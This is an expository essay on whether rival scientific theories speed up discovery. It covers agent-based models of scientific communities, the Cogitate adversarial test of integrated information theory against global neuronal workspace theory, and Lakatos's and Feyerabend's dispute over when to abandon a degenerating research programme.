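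*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested whether sparse communication makes a scientific community more reliable. The simulations covered success rates for the better option from 50.1 to 70 per cent, 1 to 6,000 trials per round and communities of 4 to 100 researchers, with at least 10,000 runs for each combination. Sparse communication improved reliability only when there were few researchers, small batches of data and small differences between the options. Otherwise it only slowed learning. The 2016 preprint called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation", a phrase missing from the published abstract.

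Communities most need help with hard problems, but a mistake on a hard problem may do little harm. If the old drug cures 50 per cent of patients and the new one 50.1 per cent, a community that wrongly settles on the old drug loses one cure per thousand patients. Limiting the sharing of results therefore helps most where a mistake does the least harm. A tiny observable difference can matter more between theories, because it may separate two very different accounts of the world, as Mercury's 43 arcseconds did. Even then, astronomers gained by collecting better data and publishing it, and keeping Le Verrier's figure from half of them would not have led to general relativity any sooner.

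Disagreement can also last for reasons unrelated to evidence. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, added a wish to act like one's colleagues to a model of this kind. An agent gains an amount k for each colleague who does the same thing and loses k for each who does something else. One of their historical examples is Ignaz Semmelweis, who in 1847 made student doctors in Vienna wash their hands before delivering babies. About 97 per cent of mothers survived when doctors washed, against 90 per cent when they didn't. For a doctor with five colleagues who don't wash, the payoff is 0.97 − 5k for washing and 0.90 + 5k for not washing. The doctor won't wash if k is more than 0.007, so a fairly weak wish to conform can outweigh a large medical benefit.

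Conformity generally made the simulated communities less accurate, and in some networks it split them permanently into groups with opposite beliefs. These groups differ from competing research programmes, though they might look similar from outside. Their members are not there because they expect their option to prove fruitful, and the groups are unlikely to reach the eventual agreement that makes disagreement useful in Zollman's model.

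### Giving the theories some content

Zollman's model describes each of its two options only by a success rate. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon tried to represent research in more detail in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009). According to Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, they treated the possible approaches to a subject as points on a map. The height of each point is how much scientists would learn by using that approach, which they can find out only by trying it.

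Some simulated scientists were followers, who preferred approaches close to ones that had worked for others. The rest were mavericks, who avoided approaches that anyone had already tried. Mavericks explored the map much better, and adding a few to a population of followers seemed to make the followers more productive too.

In 2015 J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson argued that errors in the analysis had produced some of these conclusions, and that deliberately seeking new approaches isn't always the best strategy. Johanna Thoma, also in 2015, objected that the original model suggests everyone should be a maverick, which would mean no division of labour. She traced this to implausible rules about how scientists move around the map. In her version, mixing explorers and followers did help, as long as scientists could move far enough and knew enough about each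 other's work. The benefit is therefore plausible, but it depends on details that nobody has measured in real scientists. Two points on the map also needn't contradict each other, since they may be different ways of studying the same thing.

In *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, Devezer, Nardin and colleagues (2018) simulated how quickly a community of scientists finds the statistical model that generates its data, out of 14 candidates. At each step, one scientist proposes a model, collects new data and compares the model with the current consensus. The better-scoring model becomes the new consensus. Some scientists propose small changes to the consensus, some add interactions between factors already in it, some repeat the previous experiment, and mavericks pick any of the 14 at random. Innovative research reduced the average number of steps before the community first reached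 the true model.

That is one of the few direct measurements of speed in this literature, and it favours proposing theories far from the accepted one. But a maverick who picks at random from 14 models will propose the right one about once in 14 tries. With a million possible models, the same strategy would be nearly useless. The scientists in this community also never develop a rival theory. They compare each proposal with the consensus once and drop it if it loses, whereas Lakatos wanted scientists to keep working on a programme through its early defeats.

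*An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) does include Lakatos's idea of protecting a programme. Each theory is a branching tree of 85 arguments, and a scientist needs 30 days to investigate one argument fully. Arguments in one theory can attack arguments in another. A scientist who discovers an attack looks for a defence elsewhere in the attacked theory, much as a Newtonian looks for an unseen planet. Scientists periodically count how many arguments can be defended in each theory, and switch if their own has fallen too far behind.

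Borg and colleagues varied how often members of different research groups exchange results. When each group worked on a single theory, communities that always shared results between groups were about as successful as those that sometimes did, and they finished sooner. Communities that never shared did worst. When groups did not exchange results, those containing supporters of different theories were much more successful than single-theory groups. In single-theory groups, scientists who hid problems they had found in their own theory generally did worse. These results count against isolating rival camps, though Borg and colleagues used an easier test of success than Zollman. They counted a run as successful if no theory had more people working on it than the best one.

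In the model, every attack on a theory comes from an argument in a different theory, so if there were only one theory, it would have no problems to find. Feyerabend's conclusion that scientists need rivals to find problems is therefore built into the model, and the model can't show that it is true.

### Copying what looks successful

*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) simulates scientists who build their theories as they go. Each scientist collects data from an artificial world that contains some patterns and a lot of noise, and their theory is a small neural network trained to predict the data. Scientists also exchange data and copy parts of each other's networks. Louis and Dubova ran 2,301 simulations, varying among other things how strongly scientists preferred to copy theories that fitted the available data well.

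Each theory was scored on the data its owner had collected and on a fresh sample from the world, which the scientists never saw. Theories almost always scored better on their owners' data than on the fresh sample, and the gap grew as the world became more complicated. One reason was overfitting, in which a network learns accidental features of its data and then predicts new data badly.

A strong preference for apparently successful theories made the worst theories better and the best ones worse.

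| Median error on the fresh sample | Strong preference for apparent success | No such preference |
|---|---|---|
| Worst quarter of theories | 114.3 | 168.0 |
| Best quarter of theories | 87.5 | 67.7 |

The average hardly changed. The predictions of scientists studying the same part of the world also became much more similar, leaving fewer different ideas from which a better one could develop. When Louis and Dubova ran a computer search for the rules that made theories look most successful, the search arrived at strong copying and very flexible networks. The resulting communities ranked around the 81st percentile for apparent success but only the 32nd for actual success.

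This result is the best support among these models for keeping several theories alive, because the scientists don't choose from a list that already contains the right answer. It also applies to speed in the second sense, progress per unit of work, since every community ran 2,500 experiments. How much the result matters depends on what a field needs. If one excellent theory is worth more than many adequate ones, as is often true in physics, improving the worst theories hardly makes up for making the best ones worse. Where people must act on whichever theory they have, avoiding very bad ones may matter more.

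However, one excellent theory helps a field only if its members eventually recognise it, and the simulation shows that this can be hard. The variety in the simulation also comes from individuals who copy less, not from organised camps. Louis and Dubova point out that each simulated scientist can hold only one theory at a time, and that all scientists in a community have the same copying habits. They cite Alzheimer's research as a real case of misplaced confidence in a theory, but the lecanemab and donanemab trials make that example less clear than Louis and Dubova suggest.

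### A simulated combustion dispute

*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) addresses Feyerabend's argument directly. Its simulated chemists measure how completely something burns, how much gas it takes up and how the weight of the solid changes. Simple versions of the phlogiston and oxygen theories predict the same burning and gas uptake on average, but the phlogiston theory predicts that the solid gets lighter, while the oxygen theory predicts that it gets heavier.

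In Hallgren and colleagues' model, pluralist chemists track what each theory predicts and, separately, how probable each theory is. After an observation, they use Bayes's rule to raise the probability of whichever theory had made that observation more likely. Monists have a single set of estimates for the three quantities. If the weight turns out higher than expected, a monist can only adjust the estimate, because a monist has no theories to compare.

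In the first experiment, 16 pluralists in full contact see metal lose weight for 80 rounds and gain weight from then on. They come to believe in phlogiston and later change to oxygen. The change takes time because new evidence first has to cancel the support that phlogiston has built up. During the change each chemist becomes uncertain, which Hallgren and colleagues compare to a crisis. The comparison is loose, because when there are only two theories, anyone who moves gradually from one to the other must at some point consider them equally likely. The experiment also differs from history in that the behaviour of real metals did not change partway through the eighteenth century.

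In the second experiment, solids gain weight throughout, but eight chemists measure only gas and eight measure only weight. All of them share what they think each theory predicts. If they don't share how probable they think each theory is, those who measure weight favour oxygen and those who measure gas favour phlogiston. The gas observations barely distinguish the theories, and the gas group probably favours phlogiston because the simulated phlogiston theory happens to make a slightly narrower prediction about gas. If the chemists also share how probable they think each theory is, both groups come to favour oxygen.

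The third experiment uses the change in weight again, this time with 24 chemists. After the change, four of them still see everything clearly, while the other twenty get very weak evidence about gas and weight. The twenty accept the oxygen theory within the 600 rounds only if the chemists share their opinions of the theories. Sharing only predictions makes them change their minds slightly more slowly than no communication does, although it makes their predictions somewhat more accurate.

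The third experiment measures speed only as the number of rounds a theory takes to spread once better evidence for it has arrived. It doesn't measure how fast anyone discovers that evidence or thinks of the theory, because both theories are there from the first round and the observations arrive whatever the chemists believe. Hallgren and colleagues also don't compare how long pluralists and monists take to find the right theory, which monists can't do by definition. They say their results don't establish that pluralism improves scientific discovery.

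The model shows that passing on a theory's predictions is different from passing on a judgement of the theory, and that a community can need both. It gives little support to having two committed camps, because each chemist in the model keeps both theories in mind, as Chamberlin recommended, and is committed to neither.

### Where the rivals' tests would come in

These models support the argument for insurance most strongly. It requires only uncertainty about which programme will succeed and diminishing returns from adding people to one of them, and both are common. The argument for delaying agreement is weaker, because it holds under narrower conditions and a community can often get the same protection by collecting more data. The simulations of Louis and Dubova also give good reason to be suspicious of a field in which everyone copies the current leader.

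None of the models tests Feyerabend's main claim, that rival theories lead scientists to revealing experiments which nobody would otherwise have thought of. In Zollman's model, doctors who keep prescribing the new drug produce evidence that others wouldn't, but it is about their own drug. Louis and Dubova's scientists choose experiments partly by their theories, but they prefer experiments in areas where their own theory already works. Nobody in any of the models uses one theory to work out which measurement would count against another, as Einstein did for Brownian motion.

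A modeller could add such experiments, but would then have to decide how often rivals lead to them. Suppose scientists working within the accepted theory together have a 2 per cent chance each year of establishing its decisive anomaly, so they take 50 years on average. If a tenth of them leave to develop a rival, the chance falls to 1.8 per cent. A good rival takes 20 years to mature and then leads to an experiment that raises the yearly chance to 20 per cent, while a bad rival never leads to anything useful.

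| Share of rivals that are good | Average wait for the decisive anomaly |
|---|---|
| No rival, nobody leaves | 50 years |
| 1 in 10 | 52 years |
| 1 in 5 | 49 years |
| 1 in 2 | 38 years |
| All | 20 years |

With these invented figures, developing a rival speeds up the discovery only if at least about one in six rivals is good. More simulations won't reveal the real proportion. To estimate it, somebody would have to take a large sample of rival theories, including forgotten ones, and count how many led to a test that their opponents would not have devised.

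## Can an organised test between rival theories settle the matter?

Rival theories don't automatically lead to revealing tests. Researchers take more than 20 theories of consciousness seriously, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023), but the supporters of each have mostly worked apart. *Comparing theories of consciousness* (Del Pin, Skóra and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the field's publications and found that most dealt with a single theory. The field had the variety of theories that Feyerabend recommended, but little of the mutual testing he expected it to produce.

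Some researchers now test rival theories through what they call adversarial collaboration. Supporters of each theory agree in advance on an experiment, what each theory predicts and what would count against it. In the larger projects, people with no stake in either theory collect the data.

### Kahneman and the feminist bank teller

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did the most to promote the method. He and Amos Tversky had told people about Linda, an outspoken woman who cares about social justice, and asked what she probably does now. Many people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

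Ralph Hertwig claimed that the mistake disappears when people estimate frequencies instead, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. He also thought that some people took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group. Hertwig and Kahneman tested these ideas together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). Hertwig predicted that the wordings "and are" and "who are" would remove the mistake, while Kahneman agreed only about "who are". Asking for frequencies did not by itself remove the mistake with any wording. The mistake disappeared with Hertwig's wordings when the researchers left out some filler questions, but Hertwig and Kahneman interpreted this differently. A later replication with 1,032 participants, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate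 conjunction bias*, contradicted Hertwig's view.

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman had believed that their method was new, but a few months later they acknowledged in *Erratum* (2001) that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already done something similar, with Latham and Erez as the opponents.

Kahneman did not expect his method to produce converts. "People don't change their minds," he said in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge. In the same lecture he recalled his first collaboration of this kind, with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. Most of their experiments succeeded, but they never agreed on what caused the effect they were studying.

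### Two theories of consciousness

The largest recent case began in 2018, when a group later known as the Cogitate Consortium met at the Allen Institute in Seattle to plan a contest between two leading theories.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory (IIT). He starts from features that he thinks every experience has, such as being unified, and works out what a physical system must be like to have them. He concludes that its parts must affect one another in a way that cannot be reduced to the effects of separate parts. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how far this is true. IIT's supporters think Φ is highest at the back of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, where nerve cells form dense, grid-like connections.

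Global neuronal workspace theory, or GNWT, is associated mainly with Stanislas Dehaene. According to the theory, the brain processes much information unconsciously and in parallel. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a network that broadcasts it widely, making it available for speech and decisions, for example. When it enters, there is a sudden surge of activity called ignition. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is an important part of the network.

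The theories also differ on what the brain does while someone keeps looking at the same picture. According to IIT, the activity that makes up the experience has to last as long as the experience does. According to GNWT, the workspace only needs to update when something changes, so it should ignite briefly when the picture appears and again when it disappears. In between, the brain can store the content silently.

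### What the participants saw

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, reported the first experiment in *Nature*. They recruited 256 people and recorded brain activity in three ways:

- Functional magnetic resonance imaging, with 120 people, follows changes in blood flow. It is good at showing where activity occurs but too slow to show exactly when.
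- Magnetoencephalography, with 102 people, picks up magnetic fields outside the head. It is fast but gives a blurred picture of where they come from.
- Electrodes inside the skull, in 34 epilepsy patients, are both fast and precise, but they cover only the places where doctors had put them for medical reasons.

Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each image stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and faced left, right or forward. In some blocks participants watched for a particular face and a particular object, and in others for a particular letter and a particular shape, so each kind of image was relevant to the task in only some blocks. This was important because the prefrontal cortex is also active when people make decisions and report them. If it carried information about a face that nobody had asked the participant to look for, the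 task would be less likely to explain it.

Teams with no commitment to either theory collected and analysed the data, and at least two laboratories used each method. For the two methods that record from outside the skull, the teams refined their analysis on a third of the data and tested the predictions on the rest.

| Theory | Prediction registered in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IIT | The back of the cortex carries the content of the experience, and the prefrontal cortex adds nothing | Confirmed, but GNWT also expects the prefrontal cortex to add nothing |
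| GNWT | The prefrontal cortex carries the content too | Confirmed for the kind of image, mostly not for the direction it faced |
| IIT | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | Confirmed by the agreed criteria, but not for direction |
| GNWT | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the image appears and when it disappears | Found only when it appears |
| IIT | Early visual areas stay in step with areas specialised for faces or objects | Not found |
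| GNWT | Those specialised areas briefly fall into step with the prefrontal cortex | Not found in the electrode data with the registered measure, found with another |

The analysts tested what information a brain area carries by training a computer program to work out from its activity what the person was looking at. With electrode data from the back of the cortex, the program told faces from objects more than 95 per cent of the time. With prefrontal data it managed about 70 per cent, where guessing would give 50. It could also tell which way a face was turned from the back of the cortex, but not from the prefrontal electrodes. With magnetoencephalography, it identified the face's direction from prefrontal activity 35 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 33, and even that may have been signal leaking in from elsewhere. The failure to find the face's direction in prefrontal activity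 is a problem for GNWT, because people who see a face normally also see which way it is turned.

The missing second ignition is even more awkward. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern, although more than a hundred responded when an image appeared. The analysis could detect the pattern, since it found it in ten electrodes in visual areas.

IIT did better on timing, partly because the lenient criteria required sustained activity for only one feature of the image. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex followed the image's duration, and information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second. The prediction that areas would stay synchronised failed outright. With the registered measure, the analysts found only brief synchrony in slow rhythms, and most of it was the brain's initial response to the image. An exploratory measure that excluded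 this response also showed fast rhythms linking the early visual areas with areas specialised for objects, but this link was brief too.

### Nobody conceded

The consortium presented its first results in New York in June 2023. According to Science's *'Adversarial' search for neural basis of consciousness yields first results* (2023), three neutral judges gave a qualified victory to the back-of-the-brain camp, but the other camp was far from conceding. The *Nature* paper declared no winner and described substantial challenges to both theories.

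IIT's supporters said in their published reply that the results confirmed their main claim, that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness. They blamed the missing synchrony mostly on the data, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also suggested that the synchrony might occur in slower rhythms than they had predicted, and that small eye movements after half a second might activate different nerve cells.

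The complaint about electrodes is fair. The suggestion about slower rhythms solves only half of the problem, because the synchrony that the analysts found in those rhythms ended within 0.75 seconds, even for images shown for longer, and IIT had predicted that it would last. The suggestion about eye movements is better because researchers can test it by recording from more cells in the early visual areas and tracking the eyes closely.

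*Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that GNWT's supporters also published their own interpretation. One possible defence was already in the plan for the experiment, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), which said that ignition should follow an image's disappearance "if this offset is consciously detected". Nobody asked participants whether they had noticed the images disappear, but it is hard to believe that people staring at the screen regularly missed the change to a blank. The defence is also hard to test, because asking people to report each disappearance would bring back the decision-making activity that the experiment tried to exclude.

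In September 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that presented IIT as a leading, well-tested theory, because they thought the experiment had not tested what is distinctive about it. The philosopher David Chalmers, a member of the consortium, thought that IIT had many problems but that calling it pseudoscience was wildly disproportionate. Many of the signatories repeated the charge in a journal in 2025, and Tononi and his colleagues replied.

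The signatories had a point that the experiment did not test the theory's core claims, but the same was true of its rival. *Finding the Neural Correlates to Consciousness Is Still a Good Bet*, an essay in Nautilus, also says that neither theory's core claims "were tested at all", but does not call either theory pseudoscience. Lakatos would not have called a theory pseudoscience because one experiment did not test its hard core. He would have waited to see whether the programme progressed or degenerated.

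### How much was at risk?

Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that each theory has a mathematical or computational core, which is difficult to test directly, and a proposal about where in the brain that core applies. They tested the proposals about location, which in Lakatos's terms belong to each theory's protective belt. They also warned that theorists could respond to bad results by changing the location and keeping the core.

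This was partly unavoidable. To calculate Φ, somebody has to know how a system would respond from every state it could be in. A group of just 300 nerve cells, each either firing or silent, has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. So nobody can calculate whether Φ is highest at the back of the cortex. Supporters infer this from how the cells connect, and Melloni and colleagues call the claim an auxiliary prediction.

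Newton's followers also protected their hard core, but they could use it to calculate where a planet should be. How much a test result bears on the core depends on how closely the prediction follows from the core. Suppose a reader thinks a theory's core claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and that the prediction has a 40 per cent chance of coming true even if the claim is false.

| Chance that the prediction comes true if the core claim is true | Probability of the core claim after success | Probability after failure |
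|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 45% |
| 95% | 70% | 8% |

In the first row, confidence in the core claim hardly changes whatever the result, because its supporters were only guessing at what it implied. The 1919 eclipse test was closer to the second row. Einstein's theory implied that starlight passing the edge of the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds and Newton's implied 0.87, and the two expeditions reported 1.98 and 1.61. Einstein's supporters couldn't have kept the theory and said that the bending happens somewhere else.

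Some of the Cogitate predictions were looser than others. GNWT's core claim is that people are conscious of whatever the workspace broadcasts. Participants presumably saw which way the faces were turned, so this information should have been in the workspace. If the prefrontal cortex doesn't carry it, supporters have to place that part of the workspace elsewhere or give up the claim that the workspace broadcasts everything people experience. The first change would affect only the protective belt, while the second would alter the core. For IIT, the failed prediction about synchrony mattered most, because the theory holds that causal links between areas bind the parts of an experience together. But synchrony is only an indirect sign of such links, so supporters can keep this claim even though the prediction failed.

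The philosopher Niccolò Negro thinks that scientists should judge these experiments in just this way. Negro, in *(Dis)confirming Theories of Consciousness and Their Predictions*, argues against seeing them as an elimination race, in which each test knocks out whichever theory fails. Like Lakatos, he holds that only a better programme can finally displace a programme. He proposes asking three things about a result:

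- Did supporters predict it, or did they only accommodate it afterwards?
- How central to the theory was the prediction?
- How bold was it, given what people already believed?

These questions show why IIT's apparent lead in the table is only weak evidence for the theory. Its supporters predicted the successful results, but few neuroscientists would have been surprised that visual areas contain information about what a person sees. Several other theories also place visual consciousness at the back of the brain, so the result isn't a novel fact for IIT in Lakatos's sense. The boldest predictions on either side were probably the second ignition and the lasting synchrony, and both failed.

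Negro also argues that the experiment was not a severe test by Mayo's standard, because other theories share some of the predictions. That is true of the theories as wholes, but the experiment tested some narrow claims quite severely. If the prefrontal cortex had ignited when images disappeared, the electrodes that responded strongly when images appeared would very probably have registered it. Negro is also too optimistic in saying that these collaborations should prevent theorists from dismissing results on methodological grounds. IIT's supporters blamed the methods for their failed prediction, although both sides had agreed on those methods beforehand.

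### What the exercise was good for

The strongest argument for neutral, organised tests comes from a review of research done without them. In *The ConTraSt database for analysing and comparing empirical studies of consciousness theories* (2022), Itay Yaron, Lucia Melloni, Michael Pitts and Liad Mudrik examined 412 experiments that the experimenters had interpreted in light of at least one of four leading theories. They found that a study's methods alone could predict which theory it would support. Most experimenters had also brought in the theory after seeing their results, instead of testing a prediction.

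For example, an experimenter who asks people to press a button whenever they see something will record a good deal of prefrontal activity, some of it caused by deciding and pressing. An experimenter who asks for no response will record less. The first will tend to find support for GNWT and the second for theories that place consciousness in the back of the brain, even if both are honest. Researchers can accumulate hundreds of such studies and learn little about which theory is better. Melloni, Pitts and Mudrik also led the Cogitate project, in which both sides had to accept the same task.

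The registered predictions also make later changes to a theory easy to see. Anyone can compare what IIT's supporters said about fast rhythms before the experiment with what they said about slow ones afterwards, and check whether the new version ever predicts anything. Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating programmes depends on knowing what people predicted and when.

Eccles had also committed himself in advance, but when he changed his mind in 1951, he had a well-developed chemical theory to adopt. A supporter of GNWT who became discouraged in 2023 had no such alternative, because IIT had also failed one of its tests.

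Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?* reports that Kahneman advised the team not to expect anyone to change their mind, and suggests that stubbornness can be useful when nobody knows which approach is right. The test may matter more to people who have not yet chosen a side. A student deciding which theory to work on can read the predictions and results, whatever Dehaene or Tononi makes of them. Nobody seems to have measured whether such people change direction after a test like this. In *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025) are pessimistic about evidence in this field generally. They examined several of its most debated cases and concluded that all had difficulty moving the debates between theories forward.

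The contest also probably did not speed up the findings themselves by much. Ferrante and colleagues note that two independent studies with comparable methods had obtained similar results about timing. Both appeared in 2023, two years before the *Nature* paper. The contest did add a public commitment by each side about what such results would mean. It also made both sides say what the brain does while an experience continues, a question that Ferrante and colleagues describe as previously unexplored. In this modest way, the rivals forced each other to develop their theories.

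An organised test can produce mixed results without settling how to combine them. IIT passed on timing but failed on synchrony, and researchers have no agreed rule for how much one result should offset the other. Ferrante and colleagues call for a formal way of combining such evidence. Another adversarial collaboration is attempting to develop one while testing IIT against predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (2025) separates predictions about each theory's core from those about its auxiliary parts, and discusses how to combine results from different experiments into a single measure of support.

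More tests of IIT and GNWT are to come. The *Nature* paper covers only the first of two experiments that Cogitate planned. In the second, participants fail to notice some images because their attention is elsewhere, so researchers can compare the images people see with those they miss. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans for experiments on monkeys and mice. IIT's supporters hope that denser recordings from animals will show whether their explanation of the missing synchrony was right.

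Organised tests are slow. Seven years passed between the first meeting and the *Nature* paper, and testing every pair among 20 theories would take 190 such contests. Fewer would be needed in practice, because theories often share predictions. For example, some versions of higher-order theory, another leading account of consciousness, rely on the prefrontal cortex to supply content, so the failure to find some of the expected content there counts against them too.

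## When should a losing programme be given up?

Neither side gave up its theory of consciousness after the first Cogitate experiment, and Lakatos had no rule that would have required either to do so. In his account, scientists can shelve a programme once a rival explains its successes and also predicts more. But he warned that a programme that has fallen far behind may still recover. He had once believed that every programme reaches a natural saturation point, but he dropped the idea because nobody can foresee what new versions people will invent or which of them observations will support.

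Giving up losing programmes quickly leaves a field without a rival theory to fall back on if the leading one fails, but keeping every programme spreads its researchers more thinly with each new idea.

### A comeback after a century

One of Lakatos's main examples was Prout's hypothesis of whole-number atomic weights, which chlorine's weight of 35.5 seemed to refute. After Stas rejected the hypothesis in 1860, the Swiss chemist Jean de Marignac replied that Stas's experiments were exact but that imperfect methods might still explain the discrepancies. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were averages. He was right, but according to Lakatos the theories he built on the idea were false and led to no new fact.

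James Clerk Maxwell had meanwhile argued that all hydrogen molecules must have the same mass, because otherwise chemists could separate the heavier ones, and they could not. (Harold Urey found a heavier kind of hydrogen in 1931.)

By Lakatos's standard, then, the programme did badly for about fifty years. It recovered when Frederick Soddy, who was studying radioactive elements, proposed in 1913 that atoms of one element can differ in mass. By 1920 Francis Aston had separated the two kinds of chlorine atom. About three-quarters are of the lighter kind, so the average is

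0.758 × 34.97 + 0.242 × 36.97 = 35.45.

Lakatos's conclusion that there was never a rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme seems too strong, because Prout's supporters did not bring about its recovery. Lakatos calls the recovery a side-result of progress in a distant programme, and says that Prout's followers never dreamt of building powerful centrifuges to separate the atoms. If Prout's followers had all stopped work in 1860, physicists would probably still have discovered isotopes at about the same time.

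Prout was also only partly right. Thirty-five hydrogen atoms weigh 35.27 units, nearly 1 per cent more than an atom of chlorine-35, the lighter of chlorine's two stable isotopes. The chlorine atom weighs less because some mass leaves as energy when its nucleus forms. More than half of the particles in that nucleus are also neutrons, not hydrogen nuclei.

Even so, chemists had a good reason not to forget Prout's idea. In 1901 the physicist Robert Strutt calculated that the known atomic weights had no more than one chance in a thousand of lying so close to whole numbers by accident. Prout's opponents could easily explain the exceptions, since they expected no pattern, but they could not explain why so many of the weights were close to whole numbers.

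### Feyerabend's dilemma

Feyerabend argued that cases like this leave Lakatos with two bad options: a rule that scientists must stop work on a "degenerating" programme, which would have ended programmes that later recovered, or a label that obliges nobody to do anything and so gives no guidance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them.

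Feyerabend first argued that Lakatos's standards have practical force only if they include a time limit, since an apparent decline may be the start of a longer advance. But Lakatos had criticised Popper for condemning theories too soon, and any time limit is open to the same criticism: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Feyerabend thought the standards were only a "verbal ornament" without a limit.

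Suppose a stalled programme has an even chance of containing something worth finding and, if it does, its members have a 10 per cent chance of finding it each year. Each year without success then makes it less likely that there is anything to find.

| Years without success | Chance that there is something to find | Chance of finding it in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% |
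| 20 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 0.15% |

If the same people would have a 2 per cent chance each year of an equally good result elsewhere, they should leave after about 13 years, or after about 28 if that chance is only 0.5 per cent. So there can be a good reason not to wait a little longer, depending on what else people could be doing.

However, the figures are invented, and nobody could have supplied real ones for Prout's hypothesis in 1860. The calculation shows that a time limit needn't be arbitrary in principle, but it doesn't provide a usable one.

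### Appraisal without advice

Lakatos replied that Feyerabend and Kuhn had confused appraising a programme's record with telling scientists what to work on, and that his methodology does only the first. People may rationally stay with a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, and even afterwards, as long as they don't deny its poor record. "It is perfectly rational to play a risky game," Lakatos wrote, but he thought it irrational to deceive oneself about the risk. He also wanted the scores of rival programmes recorded and publicly displayed at all times.

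This is a coherent position, but Lakatos did not keep to it. A few lines later he added that people who stick to a degenerating programme can mostly do so only in private, because journals should refuse their papers and research foundations should refuse them money. That is advice, and it has large consequences in any science that needs a laboratory. His definitions also make it difficult to separate judging a programme from giving advice about it. He explained in a footnote that rejecting a programme means deciding to stop working on it, so anyone who says that a community ought to reject a programme is saying what its members should do.

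His advice to editors would be more reasonable if they applied it to individual papers instead of whole programmes. He expected the papers they rejected to contain only solemn restatements or changes of wording that absorb contrary evidence. An editor can reject such papers and still publish one from the same programme that makes a new prediction. Funders can't do this as easily, because they have to decide before anyone knows what the work will produce.

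The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on the occasional suggestion that Lakatos had a fuller answer but died before he could write it up. It notes that Lakatos saw successive drafts of Feyerabend's argument during his last six years, and that his surviving letters contain no counterargument, only jokes about how thoroughly he would demolish his friend.

Alan Musgrave, who considered himself a student of Lakatos, tried to answer this in *Method or Madness?* (1976) by addressing the advice to the scientific community as a whole. A community can put most of its effort into progressive programmes and still leave individuals free to work on degenerating ones, so appraising programmes has practical consequences without forbidding any research. This also fits models of divided research effort, in which the best split usually leaves some people on the less promising programme. But "most"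 could mean 60 per cent or 99, and the right share can't be determined by appraising past predictions.

A reply, *Musgrave's "Appraisals and Advice"* (1978), challenged the premises of Musgrave's argument that a methodology should give advice. Its author admitted that success would be a Pyrrhic victory, because he too thought methodologies should give some advice. Musgrave later co-wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Lakatos, which still describes the dilemma as an open problem.

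Any advice of this kind also assumes that programmes with good records will go on doing well. That is plausible over short periods, when a programme's members still have obvious next steps to take, but much less so over decades. Lakatos similarly thought that his rules would remain a kind of game unless scientists also adopted some inductive principle connecting success in prediction with closeness to the truth, and he offered no proof of one.

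### Working on a theory without accepting it

Larry Laudan made the choice less stark in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) by distinguishing accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it to see what it can do. He argued that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most problems, after allowing for the number and importance of those it has left unsolved. But he thought it was always rational to pursue a theory that is currently progressing faster than its rivals, even if it has solved less overall.

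Suppose an old programme has solved 90 problems, two of them in the past decade, and a new one has solved ten, all in the past decade. An engineer should rely on the old one, while a student choosing a thesis could sensibly pick the new one.

Scientists can also work on a theory they expect to fail. Lakatos mentions that Newton developed Descartes's vortex theory in more detail to show that it was inconsistent with Kepler's laws. When a programme's supporters leave it vague, its opponents may have to make it precise before anyone can test it.

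Laudan's rule favours newcomers, because a programme's first problems are often its easiest and a short run of successes looks like a high rate of progress. It also gives scientists no reason to stay with a stalled programme. For most of the later nineteenth century, Prout's hypothesis would have failed Laudan's test of whether a theory is worth pursuing, just as it failed Lakatos's test of progress.

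The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed in 1879 that scientists should consider an idea's cost as well as its prospects. An idea with a 2 per cent chance of success that costs £10,000 to test has a higher expected return per pound than an equally valuable idea with a 40 per cent chance that costs £1 million. Peirce's reasoning would have supported an early trial of the cheap antiviral drug for Alzheimer's disease, even for people who thought it would probably fail, as it later did.

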